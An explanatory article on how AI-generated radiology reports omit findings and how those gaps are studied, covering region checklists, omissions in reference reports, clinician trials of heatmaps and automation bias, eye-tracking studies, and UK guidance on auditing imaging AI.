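| Pneumothorax | 101 | 32 | 15 |

CheXPoT therefore created new omissions, although the published average shows recall rising from 29 to 52 percent. The average rose because one of the 14 labels is "No Finding", which accounts for more than half of all positive labels, and corrected reports received it far more often. Without that label, recall fell from about 45 to 34 percent. Developers could search for omissions by reversing the comparison, using the same classifier to flag each finding that it detects but the draft does not mention.

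### A region-by-region check

A reader can also look for gaps in a report using only a list of regions. Suppose a system writes this about the chest part of the man's CT: "Trachea and main bronchi are clear. Mild scarring at the base of the left lung. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. Calcified plaque in the aorta. Liver and spleen are normal."

The reader lists the regions, here adapted from RadAgent's nine items, and marks each one as described, declared normal or unmentioned.

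| Region | Text in the report | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Airways | Trachea and main bronchi clear | Declared normal |
| Left lung | Mild scarring at the base | Described |
| Right lung | None | Unmentioned |
| Pleura | No effusion | Declared normal |
| Heart | Normal size | Declared normal |
| Aorta and mediastinum | Calcified plaque | Described |
| Upper abdomen | Liver and spleen normal | Declared normal |
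| Bones | None | Unmentioned |
| Chest wall and armpits | None | Unmentioned |
| Devices | None | Unmentioned |

A radiologist or another model takes a second look at the four unmentioned regions and answers a specific question about each, such as whether the right lung contains a nodule or mass. The nodule is in the right lung, so one of these questions directs the second reader to the region that contains it. If the other three regions are normal, the reader states this in the report so that nobody has to guess later.

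The check would have missed the nodule if the report had been slightly different. If the report had added "The lungs are otherwise clear", the right lung would have counted as normal and would not have been given a second look. If the scarring had been at the base of the right lung, the whole lung would have counted as described, even though the nodule is near the top. Checking each lobe separately solves the second problem. The first requires comparing the report's normal statements with the image. RadRef and CheXPoT can both do this, because a statement that a finding is absent is a claim that can be checked.

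The marks can also overstate how much of a region the report covers. "No effusion" rules out fluid around the lung but does not address pneumothorax or thickening of the pleura, and a normal heart size does not rule out fluid around the heart. A stricter version would list the important findings in each region, but it would require many more questions.

Even if the model that wrote the report also checks the scan again, direct questions may recover some findings it left out, as they did in Wang and colleagues' test. A radiologist would have to confirm these findings, because a model questioned this way may answer yes too often.

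### Scoring "not mentioned" as "absent"

Automatic checks often don't distinguish between a finding declared normal and one left unmentioned. Vosoughi and colleagues measured how much this matters. One model filled in a checklist of up to 12 findings from a chest X-ray, often leaving some out. A second model, without access to the image, checked whether the checklist supported one sentence from a radiology report.

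The checking models differed widely in how they handled findings that the checklist did not mention. When the sentence correctly denied such a finding, Gemma-3-4B accepted it 1 percent of the time, MedGemma-4B 79 percent and Phi-4-mini 97 percent. The same checklist could therefore pass or fail depending on which model checked it.

Entering every blank as "absent" made the checkers more consistent but not more accurate. All but Gemma-3-4B accepted at least 97 percent of the correct denials, but also 90 to 98 percent of the wrong ones. The new entries contained no information from the image, so they supported correct and wrong denials equally.

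Vosoughi and colleagues also tried to make the first model fill in every line by training a version with a penalty for blanks. This version listed all 12 findings on every checklist in the validation set, but they detected no improvement in how well the checklists separated images with a finding from those without it. A rule that every report must mention every region could fail in the same way, because the system might declare previously unmentioned regions normal without having read them any better.

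### Radiologists' reports as the answer key

Vosoughi and colleagues used radiologists' original reports as the correct answers, as many studies do. Those reports also omit findings. Kobayashi and colleagues had two radiologists review chest X-rays from a sample of 332 in the CheXpert collection, and counted a finding as present if either radiologist marked it as definitely or probably there. They then checked whether the original report mentioned it.

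| Finding | Seen on review | Not in the report | Omission rate | Reports that did not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 32 | 14 | 43.8% | 195 |
| Atelectasis | 55 | 21 | 38.2% | 213 |
| Pleural effusion | 142 | 16 | 11.3% | 81 |

The figure for enlarged hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 28 to 61 percent. It may also be too high, because an omission was counted even if only one radiologist had mistakenly called a borderline heart enlarged. Still, a standard that may lack a third or more of the enlarged hearts is poorly suited to finding omissions.

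The last column, however, shows that only 14 of the 195 reports that did not mention an enlarged heart, or 7 percent, belonged to a patient in whom the reviewers saw one. Leaving it out was usually right because most patients had normal hearts. A perfect region-by-region check of 100 X-rays with such reports would therefore find about 7 enlarged hearts. Among 100 X-rays whose reports did not mention an effusion, it would find about 20 effusions, although the researchers had deliberately varied how many patients with effusions they included.

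Findings missing from the original reports can make a more accurate model score lower when those reports serve as the answer key. Suppose one model reports exactly the 32 enlarged hearts that the reviewers saw, and another reports only the 18 that appear in the original reports. Scored against those reports, the first model has 14 false positives and a precision of 56 percent, while the second gets a perfect score. If the original report and the model's draft omit the same finding, comparing them cannot reveal the omission.

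Models trained on such reports can learn to leave out the same findings. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted the mention of an enlarged heart from 30 percent of the training cases that had one. A model trained in the ordinary way then found 68 percent of enlarged hearts, compared with 77 percent without the deletions. Their method treats an unmentioned finding as unknown and corrects for the estimated number of hidden cases. A model trained with this method found 78 percent despite the deletions.

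On real reports, training with the correction recovered no more of the omitted enlarged hearts than the same training without it. The correction assumes that radiologists leave out cases at random, but the omitted hearts differed systematically from those the radiologists had mentioned. Kobayashi and colleagues had to measure this on a separate set of 500 X-rays, labeled by majority vote of five radiologists, because the original reports could not show which findings they lacked.

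## How radiologists and hospitals use these checks

Radiologists usually see the output of these methods as a box or heatmap drawn over a scan, beside the AI system's answer. Even an accurate map helps a patient only if it leads the radiologist to a better decision, so researchers have clinicians read cases with and without the map and compare the results.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

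In theory, a heatmap could protect clinicians from a faulty model by showing them that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three possible causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

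| AI input | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have slightly increased the loss or reversed more than half of it. The explanations should have made the bias easy to notice, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Radiologists might have noticed this more often, but the study did not include them.

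In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the abnormality, and the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8 percent with boxes and 85.3 percent with examples. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6 percent with boxes and 26.1 percent with examples, which was not a clear difference. Physicians who saw boxes were quicker to follow the advice, right or wrong. Everyone received some explanation with the advice, so the experiment didn't test whether either kind is better than none.

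*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared radiologists who were given explanations of the AI's predictions with radiologists who were not, as they looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with and without lesions, was 83.8 percent with explanations and 79.1 percent without them. But both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4 percent. The explanations seem to have helped the radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find more lesions.

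Adding a saliency map to the AI's prediction can also make almost no difference to doctors' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were 82.5 percent accurate on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map could easily be due to chance.

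Trials in ordinary practice tend to test a whole product. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the nodule detection rate was 52.9 percent with AI and 32.6 percent without it. Such a trial can't show how much the marks on the images contributed to the difference. Doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up.

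### How AI marks change where readers look

An AI mark can help a radiologist verify a finding, but it can also draw their eyes away from the rest of the image. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues saw signs of both when they tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI, the radiologists looked at the lesion area for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4, and their visual coverage of the breast fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent.

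The narrower search did not make the radiologists less accurate overall. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their recall also rose, from 81.7 to 87.2 percent, but that increase could be due to chance. These averages, though, combine cancers the AI marked with cancers it missed, and a narrower search would do the most harm among those it missed.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked at that group separately. Ten UK breast-screening readers read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median recall fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The readers had seen the cases before, which should have made the second reading easier.

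Their eye movements changed much less. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. That difference seems too small to explain such a large drop in recall. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which would be a decision error. A fixation rate for the whole image can't show how often this happened.

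*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' fixation behaviour did not change when the AI's marks were correct. False marks did less damage than missing marks. On the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, where the AI's three marks had suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

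*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, the chest X-ray pilot in which boxes increased lung coverage, included only lesions with a correct box in its gaze analysis. This may be why its results seem to contradict the mammography results. The three radiologists also read 12 X-rays that contained a lesion but on which the researchers had placed no boxes. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

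| Reader | 96 marked lesions: found with boxes | Found without boxes | 12 unmarked lesions: found with boxes on | Found with boxes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 80 | 67 | 8 | 7 |
| Radiologist 2 | 95 | 79 | 2 | 8 |
| Radiologist 3 | 82 | 61 | 7 | 5 |

All three radiologists found more of the marked lesions when the boxes were on. With boxes, Radiologist 2 missed six unmarked lesions that they found without them, while the other two found slightly more of the unmarked lesions. Radiologist 2's published overall recall hardly changed (80.8 percent with boxes and 79.2 percent without), so an average would have hidden the problem. Twelve lesions are too few to show how common this problem is among radiologists. All three read the X-rays with boxes first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

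AI's effect on how people search an image may also depend on their experience. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tracked six trainees and six experts before, during and after they used AI on chest X-rays. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and measured how many changes it would take to turn one sequence of fixated cells into another. The trainees' search became less systematic with AI and stayed that way afterwards, while the experts' search did not change significantly. The trainees' change is not necessarily harmful, because searching in a fixed order did not make students more accurate.

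AI help that leaves the image unmarked may have less effect on how readers search it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight readers, two of them medical students, report 35 bedside chest X-rays on a form that was either blank or already filled in by an AI system. With the prefilled form, agreement with an expert panel rose from 0.60 to 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement) and reading time fell from 37 to 25 seconds. None of the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the two forms, but with only eight readers, the study could have missed a moderate change.

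One possible remedy is to withhold the marks until the radiologist has searched the image. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers's team is testing whether AI information should appear as soon as a case opens or only on request.

### What clinicians think of heatmaps

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five explanations for an AI system that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. Satisfaction was highest for a map of the system's certainty (4.18 out of 5) and lowest for a saliency map (3.62). In a separate ranking, the saliency map came fourth of the five, and the surgeons did not clearly prefer it to the outlines with no explanation. One surgeon commented that "you know it is looking there but not whether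 it's confident".

The surgeons wanted to know exactly where one structure ended and another began. They already knew the arteries and nerves were there, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether a disease is present. The surgeons also saw a single still image, and the researchers had drawn the maps by hand. The ratings therefore show which kind of display surgeons would like, but not whether a real saliency map would help a radiologist find a missed nodule.

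Clinicians in other studies have been more positive. In a survey described in the 2026 review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for clarity and trust. Of seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four found that explanations raised trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. The audit in Hyderabad found that radiologists do not always prefer the most precise map.

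High ratings are poor evidence that a map improves decisions. In the 2022 experiment with 220 physicians, the type of explanation changed accuracy by more than 7 points when the advice was correct, but had no clear effect on how useful the physicians thought the advice was. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, radiologists became more confident in the AI when one kind of explanation matched what they had seen. A matching explanation can't help a radiologist notice something that both they and the AI missed. Mohammad Hossein Mehrizi of Leiden University Medical Center considers these shared misses the most dangerous case, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing* (2026).

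### Showing readers what the AI did not examine

No published trial seems to have tested a display of the regions that an AI system did not examine. Such a display could, for example, shade the part of a lung outside the model's crop so that a radiologist would know to read it without the AI's help.

The closest equivalent is CoRaX, which checks the radiologist's reading instead of the AI's. RSNA reports that CoRaX corrected about 21 percent of errors in one simulated set and nearly 35 percent in another. Radiologists accepted almost 86 percent of its referrals in the first set and about 78 percent in the second. So radiologists will often follow a prompt to look again, at least when the errors are simulated.

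A trial of an AI coverage display would need lesions both inside and outside the area shaded as unexamined. Readers might find more lesions in the shaded area but search the rest less carefully, because they assume the AI has checked it. A trial that measured only the first effect would make the display look better than it was.

### Auditing disagreements

Hospitals can look for missed findings without access to the model. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for UK hospitals, recommends regularly comparing the AI's output with a reference standard, ideally a pathology result or the patient's eventual outcome, though the radiologist's report can also be used. It also recommends tracking how often the AI and radiologists disagree and looking for patterns in the errors.

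The guidance includes a protocol for auditing software that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The audit starts in "shadow mode", with the AI running but its results hidden from clinicians:

1. Search the radiology reports for pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
2. Match each report with the AI's result.
3. Have an expert radiologist review the X-rays on which they disagree.
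4. Calculate the AI's recall and its other accuracy measures.
5. Calculate the enhanced detection rate, which is the number of pneumothoraces that only the AI found divided by all confirmed pneumothoraces.
6. Repeat the audit once clinicians can see the results.

A simpler version covers only the X-rays that the AI flagged. It shows how many flags were correct but can't reveal a pneumothorax that the AI missed.

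Even the full audit does not detect cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Suppose 1,000 X-rays include 100 pneumothoraces. The AI finds 80, the radiologists' reports mention 85, and 72 of these are the same cases. The audit confirms 93 pneumothoraces, 8 of which only the AI found, for an enhanced detection rate of 9 percent. The 7 cases that both missed count as normal, so the AI's recall appears to be 80/93, or 86 percent, when it is really 80 percent. If the hospital reviewed a random 100 of the roughly 900 X-rays that both had called clear, it would find fewer than one of the 7 on average. Checking later scans and patient outcomes is a more efficient way to find them.

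Radiologists and the AI may miss more of the same cancers after the AI goes live. In Taib and colleagues' test, readers caught 71 percent of the cancers the AI missed when reading without it and 39 percent when reading with it. If the same happened in practice, counting disagreements would reveal fewer of the AI's misses in live use than in shadow mode. The disagreement rate would fall, and the AI would appear to have improved. Shadow mode is therefore the better time to measure what the AI misses.

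The College gives an invented example in which disagreement over pneumothorax rises from 3 to 8 percent between audits, prompting a review of the affected cases. A hospital should investigate an unexplained fall in disagreement just as readily.

### Asking suppliers about excluded anatomy and failed scans

The College's questions for suppliers cover failure rates, known limitations and how the company investigates missed findings. Under its guidance, suppliers should also train staff on where their product tends to fail, such as on nodules beside the mediastinum. Hospitals can find other places to ask about in published failure analyses of commercial detectors.

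The ways in which a scan can fail to reach a model suggest more specific questions:

- Which series does the product read, and what does it do if it receives the wrong one?
- Does it crop the scan or apply an organ mask, and which anatomy can this remove?
- What slice thickness does it need, and what is the smallest finding it is designed to detect?
- If it can't find the organ or finish processing, does the radiologist see an error message or a result that looks normal?

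In an illustrative case from the guidance, a hospital used an AI tool to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool was not designed for children and did not prioritise the scan of a child with bleeding in the skull. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but assumed the AI would flag it, and the report came several hours late. The hospital then began moving every child's head CT to the top of the list automatically. A visible "not analysed" label could also have warned the staff.

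### Testing again after updates

UK regulations require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, and to record each program's current version and the year they installed it. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends extending the inventory to other imaging AI. An investigator needs the version number to know whether an old audit still applies.

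One of the College's case studies describes an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT. The hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, and the two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80 percent of cases. In about 20 percent of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison could not show which version was right, so a hospital also needs to test the software on scans where experts have already confirmed the nodules.

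Changes to the scanner can have the same effect. After one site updated its mammography system, an AI tool flagged nearly half of all examinations, three times its previous rate. The AI had not changed, and resetting its threshold solved the problem. Staff are likely to notice a sudden rise like this, but they might not notice for months if an update made the tool miss more cancers. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of cases that represents the hospital's own patients. If the hospital includes lesions that the AI has missed before, it can also check whether the AI detects them after an update.

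### What suppliers have to disclose

In the European Union, the AI Act classifies many medical imaging products as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to provide instructions covering performance, limitations, human oversight and logging, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. A regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028, so the Act's logging requirement does not yet apply to them. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices.

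In the United States, the FDA oversees software that analyses medical images, whether or not the software explains its answers. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles that encourage suppliers to describe a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data.

British law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, and the College advises hospitals to ask for the monitoring plan or a summary of it. A radiologist would not necessarily learn from that plan, or from the instructions the EU requires, which part of a particular patient's scan the software did not examine.
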